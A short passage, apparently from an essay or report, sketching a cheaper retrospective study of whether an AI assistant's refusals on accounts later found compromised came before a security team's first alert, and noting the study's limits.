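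A cheaper study could examine past incidents by taking accounts that intruders are known to have used, checking whether the assistant refused any requests before the SOC's first alert, and comparing the results with similar accounts that were not compromised. This would be less conclusive than a trial, because the SOC may never have discovered the intrusions that refusals would have revealed. Companies would also need to have been saving the model's replies when the incidents happened, and many logs don't include replies by default.
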